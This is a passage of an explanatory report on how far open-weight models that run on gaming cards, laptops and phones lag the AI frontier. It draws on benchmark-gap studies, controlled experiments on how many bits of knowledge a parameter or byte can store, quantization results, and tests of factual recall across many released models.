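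Open models were 4 to 6 months behind the frontier on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because some developers train on material close to the tests or fail to filter the test questions out of their training data. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap is even larger on real work, since companies with many business customers learn more about what those customers need.

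Some of the difference could come from how the private tests are run. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models cross thresholds early. Few of the benchmarks had results for every important model, so the researchers had to judge which crossings to count. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make the first judgments and overruled some of them. These problems probably don't explain all of the difference between public and private tests, because it is so large, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

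### Whether the gap is growing

The studies disagree about whether the gap is growing. Ihle and colleagues found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an analysis of version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, found that the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026. R1 came out only a month after V3 and was much better at reasoning, which explains the disagreement about the start of 2025 but not why the studies found opposite trends afterwards.

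A later change to the index suggests that the choice of tests is at least part of the answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, in which 60% of the index rests on private test sets or held-out answers. The best open model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. The new version also has different and harder tasks, such as scientific research in a terminal, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping tests or answers private. But the result is in line with the LessWrong study.

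Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared directly, so Artificial Analysis launched a second scale, the Progress Index, for tracking models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to measure how far open-weight models trailed the frontier on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points, while the frontier stood at 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only public models, so the labs may have reached these scores earlier in private.

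### Why the estimates range from two months to two years

People who run models at home often report a much longer lag. One informal community estimate puts laptops about 25 months behind the frontier. The studies above deserve more weight, but their results can be consistent with this estimate because the two measure different things.

| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
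| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model of any size | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Best open-weight model of any size | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models of any size | 4 months on average |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Best open-weight models of any size | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
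| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Best open-weight models that fit a gaming card | 6–12 months on average |
| Community estimate | Models that run on a laptop | About 25 months |

The size limit lengthens the lag considerably. Kimi K2.6, a very large open-weight model, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's ECI in April 2026. A closed model had passed that score by November 2025, so the lag is at least five months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted 35B model with 3B active parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. A model of that size would fit a gaming card, but a closed model had passed its score by April 2025, at least ten months earlier. Both lags are rough because each score is uncertain by several points. The lag would be longer still on an ordinary 16 GB laptop, which has less than half as much memory available for a model as the gaming card.

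The LessWrong study found that the choice of tests can nearly double the measured lag. If small models lose as much on private tests as large ones do, Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lag for gaming cards would rise to about thirteen months. People who judge a model by how well it does their own work are in effect using a private test, often one with long tasks, where small models do worst.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and its lag then grew by a day every day, to 93 days by December 3. A lag measured at release is therefore the shortest that users will see. All of these studies measure how long ago the frontier was as good as an open model is now. Open models could take more or less time than that to match today's frontier.

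### Gaming cards against the frontier of late 2025

To be no more than a year behind the frontier in December 2026, a model would have to match GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November and December 2025. The strongest candidate for a 32 GB graphics card is Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026. Like other 27B models, it fits easily at 4 bits per weight.

Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest score among 135 open-weight models with 4B to 40B parameters (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). This is one point behind GLM-5.2, which has more than 25 times as many parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

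DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on version 4.1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, as the first closed model at that level. If that list is complete, the frontier models of late 2025 all scored below 44.

The data may be incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 12 days before Sonnet 4.6 and scores higher on the ECI, so Opus should have been the first. But the next score up, GLM-5.2's 51, supports the same conclusion. The first closed model to reach it was GPT-5.4, in March 2026.

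Scores also differ slightly between versions 4.1 and 4.1.1. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the first and 53 on the second, so Qwen3.8 27B's 52 on version 4.1.1 is equivalent to about 50 on version 4.1. That is at least six points above any model from 2025, so on this index a model that runs on a 32 GB gaming card clearly beats the 2025 frontier. A closed model first scored 50 in February or March 2026, so the lag was about half a year when Qwen3.8 27B came out and about nine months by early December. A laptop with enough memory can run the same model more slowly, but an ordinary 16 GB laptop can't hold it at 4 bits.

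The score of 52 depends on very long reasoning. Qubrid, a cloud computing company, relays scores of 44 for the model at medium effort and 35 without reasoning. Allowing for the difference between versions, the medium-effort score is too close to the late-2025 frontier to tell whether the model matches it. Without reasoning, the model probably falls short.

The model wrote 160 million tokens to complete the index at the highest effort setting, compared with 75 million at medium. An RTX 5090 working on one request at a time would need over two weeks to write the 160 million tokens, even at its bandwidth ceiling of about 120 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports severe software bottlenecks, so the actual time would be longer.

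Other evidence is less favorable. On the ECI, the 35B Qwen model of February 2026 was about nine points below GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7. A gaming-card model would have had to gain about nine points in six months to close that gap by August. The frontier took over eight months to gain eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A jump that fast is possible, and Qwen3.8 27B scored 14 points higher than its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, on the Artificial Analysis index. But part of that gain could come from tuning to the kinds of tasks in the index.

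Version 5 of the index gives more reason for caution. In October 2026, the leading closed model scored 58 on it and no model with released weights scored above 32, so Qwen3.8 27B can't have either. Meta's 30B Muse Glimmer scores 6, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model* (2026). These scores can't be compared with a 2025 model's score on version 4.1, but they show that small models fall much further behind when the tests are new, private and hard.

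If private tests lengthened Qwen3.8 27B's lag as much as they did for open models in general, its lag at release would grow from six months to about eleven. The model would then match the frontier of September 2025 and fall slightly short of December's. This correction is probably too large, because some of the tests in version 4.1 were already private. The evidence suggests that a model running on a 32 GB card roughly matches last year's frontier on reasoning-heavy tasks, with a clear lead on the index and a much smaller lead, if any, on unfamiliar work.

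Qwen3.8 27B is weaker on stored facts. It scores −6 on the current version of AA-Omniscience, meaning it gives more wrong answers than right ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Recall makes up only a small part of the index, so a model can match an older frontier model's overall score while storing far fewer facts.

Some users care more about what a model can do than how far it lags the frontier. One developer who commented on the LessWrong study has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses to code with a local model, Qwen3.6 27B. It handles much of the routine work but needs close supervision, which helps the developer keep understanding the code.

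### Phones against the frontier of late 2025

Phones do not match last year's frontier. The evidence is less direct because the phone benchmark uses different tests from the main index, but it consistently supports this conclusion.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis compared open-weight models under 32B parameters on the version of the index then in use. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, level with GPT-5 at medium effort. That model is too large for a phone even at 4 bits, but Qwen3.5 9B, a third of the size, fits. The 9B model is very unlikely to beat the 27B model, so it probably falls short even of GPT-5 at medium effort. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had overtaken it by the end of that year.

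Newer phone models have not done much to change this. The top models in the August 2026 phone benchmark scored only about two points higher than Qwen3.5 9B, whether answers were limited to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

On GPQA Diamond, one of the phone benchmark's five tests, Qwen3.5 9B scored 79% at 4 bits. In Epoch AI's data, the first frontier model to reach 79% was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about 18 months before the phone benchmark came out. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 85% and Grok 4 87%. The test has only 198 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, and the two sets of scores come from different testers. Small models do better on GPQA Diamond than on most tests, so the lag on most other work is likely to be longer.

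The investor Tunguz writes that Qwen3.5 9B "matches December's frontier across the board" while running in 12 GB of memory. The claim is based on a comparison with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, so even if the scores are right, they don't show that the model matches December's frontier. Also, only about half of a 12 GB phone's memory is available for a model.

Phones are still far behind the frontier on the harder tasks in the current version of the index. Artificial Analysis gives MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, a score of 11, the highest of any open-weight model with under 4B active parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model takes over 8 GB, slightly too much for a phone. It generates an average of 84,000 tokens per task. Even if a top Android phone could hold it, the bandwidth rule implies a maximum of about 54 tokens a second, so each task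 would take at least 26 minutes.

Shrinking a 27B model to one or two bits per weight would bring phones closer to last year's frontier only if the model kept most of its ability.

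## Controlled experiments on how much information a parameter can store

How far a model can shrink before it loses ability depends partly on how much information training stores in each parameter. To measure this, researchers have trained small models from scratch on made-up data, whose information content they can calculate exactly. Released models are poorly suited to this because outsiders rarely know exactly what the training data contained, and test scores don't measure the amount of knowledge stored. For example, Meta's Llama 70B scored 63.6% on a world-knowledge benchmark and the 7B version scored 48.9%, but this doesn't mean that the larger model, with ten times the parameters, holds only 1.3 times as many facts.

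### Counting bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used imaginary people. A program gives each person a random name and picks the person's attributes at random from fixed lists: 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. A random choice among $n$ options carries $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so the attributes of one person carry

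$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The program then writes a short biography, choosing each sentence from 50 templates and shuffling the sentences. A model with a slightly modernized version of OpenAI's old GPT-2 design trains only on these biographies. Training repeats each person's facts 1,000 times, almost always in different words.

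The probabilities that the model gives to the right answers show how much it has learned. If it gives the right birth city a probability of 1 in 200, it is only guessing and has learned nothing. If it has narrowed the choice to four equally likely cities, it has learned $\log_2(200/4)$, or 5.6 of the 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li add this up over all $N$ people, treat names the same way, and divide by the number of parameters $P$:

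$$\text{storage capacity} = \frac{N(\log_2 N_0 - u_{\text{name}}) + N(\log_2 S_0 - u_{\text{attributes}})}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and each $u$ is the model's average remaining uncertainty in bits. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that, for random data like this, the weights must contain at least about as many bits as the formula gives, so a model can't score well without storing the information.

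Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at about 2 bits of stored information per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When the data contained 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned nearly all of it. The peak barely changed with model depth, the number of attributes or the length of the values. It was also about the same for the Llama and Mistral architectures.

The models could also answer questions about the facts they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people, such as when a person was born, and then tested them on the other half. Their accuracy was close to their accuracy in completing the original biographies, except in models filled to capacity, where it was lower by a factor of 1.2.

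### Rare facts, junk data and inactive experts

Under good conditions, with 1,000 exposures to each fact, a model can store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording. A single pass over the web might include a million exposures to the capital of the United States but only a few to a minor treaty, so a model is likely to store obscure facts less efficiently than famous ones. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 also stored about 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs, which use a type of layer that learns more slowly.

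Junk data reduced capacity far more. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts biographies of 100 million other people, each appearing too rarely for the model to learn. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, the model's capacity for them was 20 times lower than without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than the junk-free result at 100 exposures. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity, presumably because the model learned it quickly and could then ignore it.

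Starting every useful biography with a special marker, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. The models learned to favor the marked text without being told it was useful. Developers of small models can therefore gain a lot of factual recall by cleaning and labeling their data, without making the model larger.

A mixture-of-experts model can store facts across all its experts, even though it uses only some of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. If only active parameters could hold facts, capacity per stored parameter would have fallen about 11-fold. It fell by a factor of 1.3, or 1.5 with 100 exposures. Inactive experts are therefore a good use of a phone or laptop's memory, at least for storing facts. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of whether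 heavily quantized small models can still define rare words, found signs that inactive experts also store facts in released models, but it included only two mixture-of-experts models.

### Filling a model with random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Because no pattern connects the tokens, a model can predict a sequence only by memorizing it.

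The team trained each model on larger and larger sets of sequences and calculated how many bits it had memorized:

$$\text{bits memorized} = 704 \times \text{number of sequences} - \text{bits still needed to write them out with the model's help}$$

The models stored small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total information stored stopped rising, and the team took this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences.

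The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and capacity grew almost in proportion to size. For models trained at 16 bits, the best fit was 3.64 bits per parameter, and the average across models was 3.51. Training at 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so nearly all of the extra bits went unused. Morris and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds on capacity, since training doesn't necessarily find the best possible weights.

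With real text, the difficulty is to tell memorization from generalization. A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have memorized that line or may be able to multiply. Morris and colleagues use a second model as a reference, usually a larger one trained on much more text, to represent what a good model could predict from general knowledge of the language. For a passage $x$, they count only what the first model adds:

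$$\text{memorized bits} = \log_2 \frac{\max(p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{reference}}(x))}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If the reference model predicts the passage as well as the model being tested, the count of memorized bits is zero. If the tested model gives the passage a probability 1,000 times higher than the reference does, it has memorized about 10 bits of it. Random strings don't require a reference model, because no general prediction can do better than guessing at random.

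The team's models memorized individual passages of web text until they ran out of capacity. With more data, they memorized less and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation is that a full model can lower its error further only by finding patterns that many passages share. Modern models are trained on far more data than they can memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8B model can memorize about 29 billion bits. Meta trained its 8B Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 500 tokens for each bit it could memorize.

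### Why one experiment gives 2 bits and the other 3.6

The two experiments count different information. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their models also have to learn the sentence templates, the spelling of 300 universities and how to find a fact when the wording changes. Morris and colleagues count everything their models learn, and each random string appears in only one form.

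Their models also saw each sequence more often. A million training steps with 2,048 sequences each would show each of 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures in the biography experiment. In one of the team's tests, the model reached only around 80% of the plateau with 4 million sequences, each seen about 500 times, and around 55% with 8 million, each seen about 250 times. The number of exposures therefore matters for random strings too, and probably explains some of the difference.

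A third measurement was lower than both. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the random-data method to small models that read four tokens and predict one random label, and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter. This setup may fill the weights less efficiently, since each example teaches the model only one token. The result shows that these figures depend on the model's design and training method and are not universal constants.

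The 2-bit figure is better for estimating how many facts a model can recall, because the data behind it look more like facts and the models could answer questions about them.

### How many bits fit in a byte

A device's memory limits a model's size in bytes rather than its number of parameters. A byte holds 8 bits, so no model can store more than 8 bits of information per byte, however it was trained. A file of $B$ bits has only $2^B$ possible values, so it can encode at most $2^B$ different sets of facts.

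How much information a byte of model can store depends on the precision of the weights. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so 3.6 bits per parameter is 1.8 bits per byte, and 2 bits per parameter is 1 bit per byte. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity, which gives 2 bits of knowledge per byte, a quarter of the 8 bits a byte can hold. Rounding to 4 bits instead made the model file half as big but cut capacity by about two thirds, to 0.7 bits per parameter, or 1.4 bits per byte.

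Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that 4-bit models would do better if training accounted for the rounding. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this with the biography method on models of up to 50 million parameters. The table shows their best results at about 25 million parameters, next to those of the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Weights | Bits per parameter | Bits per byte |
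|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 32-bit | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Morris and colleagues | 16-bit | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 16-bit | 2 | 1.0 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 8-bit, rounded after training | 2 | 2.0 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 4-bit, rounded after training | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | 8-bit, rounded during training | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | 4-bit, rounded during training | 1.2 | 2.5 |
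| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | 3-bit, rounded during training | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | Three values (about 1.6 bits), rounded during training | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The per-byte figures for the quantized models are slightly too high because they leave out the scale factors that groups of weights share. The last two figures are overstated by more, because the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back stayed at 4 bits. Even so, 4-bit training clearly stores more information per byte than 8-bit training. Going below 4 bits brings no further gain, because the amount of information each weight holds shrinks by almost the same proportion as its size, or by more.

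Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried several standard methods of rounding to fewer than 4 bits after training, and none preserved a measurable amount of knowledge. Even at 4 bits, their models lost over 90% of their capacity, far more than Allen-Zhu and Li's did. That may be because Paudel and Sheshappanavar gave every model more facts than it could hold, which leaves no spare capacity to absorb rounding errors.

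The usual quality measures can hide such losses. With the standard training schedule, a 25-million-parameter model with three-valued weights was only 1.6 times worse than the 16-bit version on perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, but its measured storage capacity was 11 times lower. The model had learned more earlier in training and then lost most of it late in training. A different schedule prevented much of the loss. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the problem to one detail of the biographies, the birth month, which the model never learned to predict. Its other predictions hardly changed, so they leave open how much of the measured drop is lost knowledge.

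Two bits per byte is therefore a reasonable estimate for a well-trained model, though the hard limit is 8. Small models trained at 4 bits have reached almost 2.5. Morris and colleagues didn't test 8-bit weights, but if rounding to 8 bits preserved their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would store 3.6 bits per byte.

### What a 4 GB phone model could know

A 4 GB model fits on a phone with 12 GB of memory and leaves room for the KV cache. It could be a 7B model at 4.5 bits per weight, or a much larger model at lower precision such as Bonsai 27B. The absolute ceiling is the same for both:

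$$4 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} \times 8 = 32 \text{ billion bits}$$

At 2 bits per byte, the model holds 8 billion bits. A typical attribute in the biographies takes about 8 bits (47.6 divided by six), so the model could hold a billion such facts. These facts take unusually few bits because the count assumes that the list of possible answers is already stored in the model. At 50 bits per fact, enough for an unusual name or a long number, the model could hold 160 million facts, or more than 20 for each of the roughly 7 million articles in the English Wikipedia.

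*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) derives, for a simplified linear memory, that a prompt with $k$ possible continuations takes $k$ times as much capacity as a prompt with one. If large models behave similarly, storing the list of a band's members takes more capacity than storing its singer's name, even before counting the extra names.

Most 4 GB models today probably hold less than 8 billion bits of information. A 7B model with parameters rounded to about 4 bits each after training would hold around 5 billion bits at 0.7 bits per parameter, or 100 million facts at 50 bits each. If each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the model could hold half as many.

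Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and at most 16 billion in the textbooks, so their estimate implies less than 0.7 bits per word. At that rate, Wikipedia alone would contain about 3 billion bits, and the 4 GB model would have room for it and a good part of the textbooks. At 2 bits per byte, a model would need 7 GB to hold all 14 billion bits, which is slightly too large for today's phones but fits easily on a gaming card.

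This comparison is much less certain than the capacity figures, because Allen-Zhu and Li didn't measure how much knowledge a word contains. Ordinary compression programs need several bits per word, so the estimate assumes that most of the text is phrasing and repetition. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, made by Lu and colleagues in 2024, that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, in 100 passes over the data. Wikidata covers many obscure subjects that have no Wikipedia article, and 100 passes is too few to fill a model to capacity, but the gap still shows that the number of parameters needed depends heavily on which facts the model must store.

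Phone models seem to know less than their size allows, even if Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is several times too low. The best one answered only 15% of the recall questions in the phone benchmark. Those questions may be harder than typical Wikipedia facts, and a real model also needs space for grammar, many languages and programming. It is also likely that the models saw facts too few times during training and that their training data contained too much junk, and developers can address both problems.

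### A different kind of capacity

A 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, also gives a formula for the capacity of language models, but means something else by it. Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, compare a model to a radio link. Claude Shannon's theory of communication sets a limit on how much information such a link can carry, given its bandwidth and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. In the analogy, the number of parameters $N$ determines the bandwidth and the number of training tokens $D$ the signal:

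$$C = a N^{\alpha} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{b D^{\beta}}{c (DN)^{\gamma} + d D^{\delta} + e}\right)$$

All the other letters are constants the researchers fit to test results. They define $C$ as one divided by the model's average prediction error (its loss) on a set of Wikipedia text. $C$ therefore measures how well the model predicts text, not how many bits it stores, so it is not evidence for or against the figures of 2 and 3.6.

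Older scaling formulas predict that more parameters and more training always help. Ouyang and colleagues tested trained models from the Pythia family, which have up to 12B parameters, by rounding their parameters to 4, 3 and 2 bits. At 4 bits, larger and longer-trained models were still better. At lower precision, more training or more parameters made the rounded model worse beyond a certain point. For a fixed number of bytes, a smaller model at higher precision may therefore be better than a huge one rounded to 2 bits with this method.

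The formula's main achievement is predicting how a larger model responds to random noise in its weights. The team fit it to models of up to 6.9B parameters trained on up to 180 billion tokens, then tested it on the 12B model trained on up to 307 billion tokens. It explained about 85% of the variation, compared with 31% for the Chinchilla formula, which has no term for noise. Its advantage for quantization is small, since rival formulas that allow for damage to the weights fit those results almost as well. The quantization test also covered only rounding after training, which Paudel and Sheshappanavar also found to work badly at low precision.

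### Why these limits don't apply to reasoning

The capacity experiments use random facts because random facts can't be compressed. Real facts are more connected. For example, a person born in Lyon is probably French and speaks French, so a model may need fewer bits to store these facts than a simple count suggests. A skill such as long division can be even more compact.

In a small-scale experiment, Song and Ye trained models to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 113 numbers, the complete table has 12,656 answers and would take about 87,000 bits to memorize. The models saw half of the table and had to work out the rest. By the researchers' own measure of capacity, the smallest models that succeeded had room for slightly less than half the table, yet they got nearly all of it right. They must have found a method that takes up less space than the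 answers.

This doesn't show that reasoning takes almost no space, because the saving was only a little over twofold and modular division is far simpler than writing software. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to store the skills of a good programmer, and the experiments with biographies and random strings don't measure that. The 2-bit figure for facts is also less certain for large models, because the largest model in the biography experiments had about half a billion parameters. Applying the figure to a 7B phone model means extrapolating 14-fold, and to a 27B model more than 50-fold.

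## Tests of factual recall in released models

The capacity experiments used invented facts and models of at most half a billion parameters. Outsiders don't know how often each fact appeared in a released model's training data, but they can ask many models the same obscure questions and check whether larger models get more right. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, did this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions and 201 models.

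### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li took 557 questions from Wikidata, mostly about founding years and geography. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote 401 more, and Li added 97 by hand or from earlier work. About four fifths of GPT-5's questions were easy, whatever difficulty Li requested, so the three hardest tiers contain only the Wikidata questions and the ones about computer scientists.

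Six reference models, from the 0.5B version of Qwen 2.5 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it, and tier 7 holds the questions none of them could answer. Each tier has 200 questions, and a model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. In the current version of the paper, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero.

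| Tier | Example | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 27B | Kimi K2, 1,000B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | The composer of the Enigma Variations | 79% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | The year Hunan Normal University opened | 26% | 68% | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | The year the journal *Cancer* first appeared | 7% | 28% | 36% | 85% | 96% |
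| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 6% | 8% | 15% | 69% | 95% |
| 6 | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 3% | 5% | 6% | 22% | 67% |
| 7 | Where the river Bolshaya Khopa ends | 13% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Average | | 33% | 44% | 46% | 69% | 83% |

All five models answer nearly all tier 1 questions correctly, but the smaller models' accuracy falls steeply after that. Tier 7 is a weak measure of knowledge, since the 4B model outscores the 1,000B one there, presumably by guessing.

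The small models also rarely decline to answer when they can't recall a fact. Qwen3.5 9B answered 75% of the tier 5 questions incorrectly and 8% correctly.

### How recall grows with size

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, against the logarithm of their size. With $N$ in billions of parameters, the line is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159 \times \log_{10} N$$

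A 4B model should therefore score about 34%, a 27B model 47% and a 1,000B model 72%. Doubling a model's size adds about 5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 16. In this fit, size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.91$).

The way Li chose the questions probably inflates that figure. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model knew the answer and a larger one didn't. This removes ambiguous questions, but also real cases in which the smaller model knew more.

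Individual models can also be far from the line. Qwen3.5 9B scores like a typical 18B model, while Hermes 3, with 405B parameters, scores like a 22B one because it declines to answer most of the hard questions. A model size estimated from its score could be three times too high or too low.

Even with that much error, the results put small models much further behind the frontier on rare facts than on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two of the frontier models of late 2025, scored 71% and 68%. An open-weight model on Li's line would need roughly 570B to 890B parameters to match them, or 20 to 30 times as many as a gaming card can comfortably hold at 4 bits. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, first released in March 2023, scored 62%, while no open-weight model in the study with up to 40B parameters scored above 55%. On this test, the lag for gaming PCs is around three years, compared with about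 half a year for Qwen3.8 27B on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen3.8 27B came out too late for the study, but it would have to score far above the line to change this conclusion.

### Why inactive experts count

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the active number. Across 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, and active parameters explained 41%. This is probably because facts are spread over all the experts, as in the biography experiments, and the experts that hold a fact can stay inactive until a question requires it.

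Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 45%, which is closer to the 48% that Li's line predicts for a model with its 30B total parameters than to the 32% it predicts for one with its 3B active parameters.

Two researchers signing as Benjamin and Lawrence checked Li's work in the LessWrong post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026). They examined the paper's first version, in which the two figures were 79% and 51%, and found that part of the gap is a statistical artifact. Most of these models have between 10B and 40B active parameters, and this narrow range by itself lowers the share of variation that active parameters can explain. When they compared errors in predicted size instead, active parameters did only about 13% worse than total parameters. They still agreed with Li's conclusion, because a mixture-of-experts model with 600B total parameters recalls about as much as a dense model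 of that size.

This favors computers with a lot of memory. GPT-OSS-120B scored 56%, ten points more than Gemma 3 27B. It fits on a 128 GB laptop and uses few enough parameters per token to run at a reasonable speed.

### Recall at a fixed size has barely changed

Li's central result concerns time. Li added each model's release date to the equation, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

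$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 \times \text{months}$$

The monthly change in accuracy for models of the same size, $\beta_2$, was +0.0013 (95% interval −0.0004 to +0.0033), or about 1.6 percentage points a year. Since the interval includes zero, the data show no clear improvement. The same calculation on developers' published GPQA Diamond scores gave a gain of 2 points a month, or 24 a year. The densing law, a claimed trend in capability per parameter, would have implied a gain of about 15 points a year on Li's questions.

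Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, scored 43.8%, and Qwen3.5 9B, from 2026, scored 44.1%. The newer model gets 79% on GPQA Diamond, a score no frontier model had reached when Llama 3 came out, but it is hardly better at recalling rare facts.

Recall may still be improving slowly. The estimated gain of 1.6 points a year is equivalent to making a model about 28% larger each year, and the top of the interval is equivalent to nearly doubling its size each year. Leaving out the six models with under a billion parameters raises the estimate to 2.4 points a year, which falls just short of statistical significance. Adjusting for whether models reason before answering lowers it to about 0.9. The data do rule out that recall has improved anywhere near as fast as reasoning.

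Longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing facts either. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode, and reasoning raised the average score by only 2.3 points. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all in tier 7. Reasoning can sometimes help a model recall a fact it half remembers, but the model can't deduce something like the year a museum was founded.

### Full weights or too few repetitions?

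Li attributes the flat trend to facts being incompressible, so that each one needs its own space and a model of a given size can hold only a limited number. Another explanation is that small models have spare capacity, but most rare facts appear too few times in training for the models to learn them. The biography experiments support this second explanation, since models stored less when each fact appeared fewer times.

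Li's own data also show that repetition matters. Models got the names of obscure places and institutions right 30% of the time, compared with 73% for prominent ones. For founding years, the figures were 26% and 47%. Texts that mention a famous bridge always give its name but seldom the year it opened, so fame helps a model learn the name much more than the date. Similarly, at most 15% of the models recognized any one researcher with fewer than 50 citations.

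Both explanations predict a flat trend as long as developers don't deliberately teach small models obscure facts. Developers have had little reason to do so, because most of the benchmarks they compete on reward reasoning. If the weights are full, only more memory will help, but if rare facts appear too seldom in the training data, a developer could beat Li's line by repeating them more often. Li's results can't show which explanation is right, but the capacity estimates for phone models suggest that at least some of the shortfall comes from training.

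### What the reanalysis changed

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, drew attention mainly for its estimates of the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two important problems.

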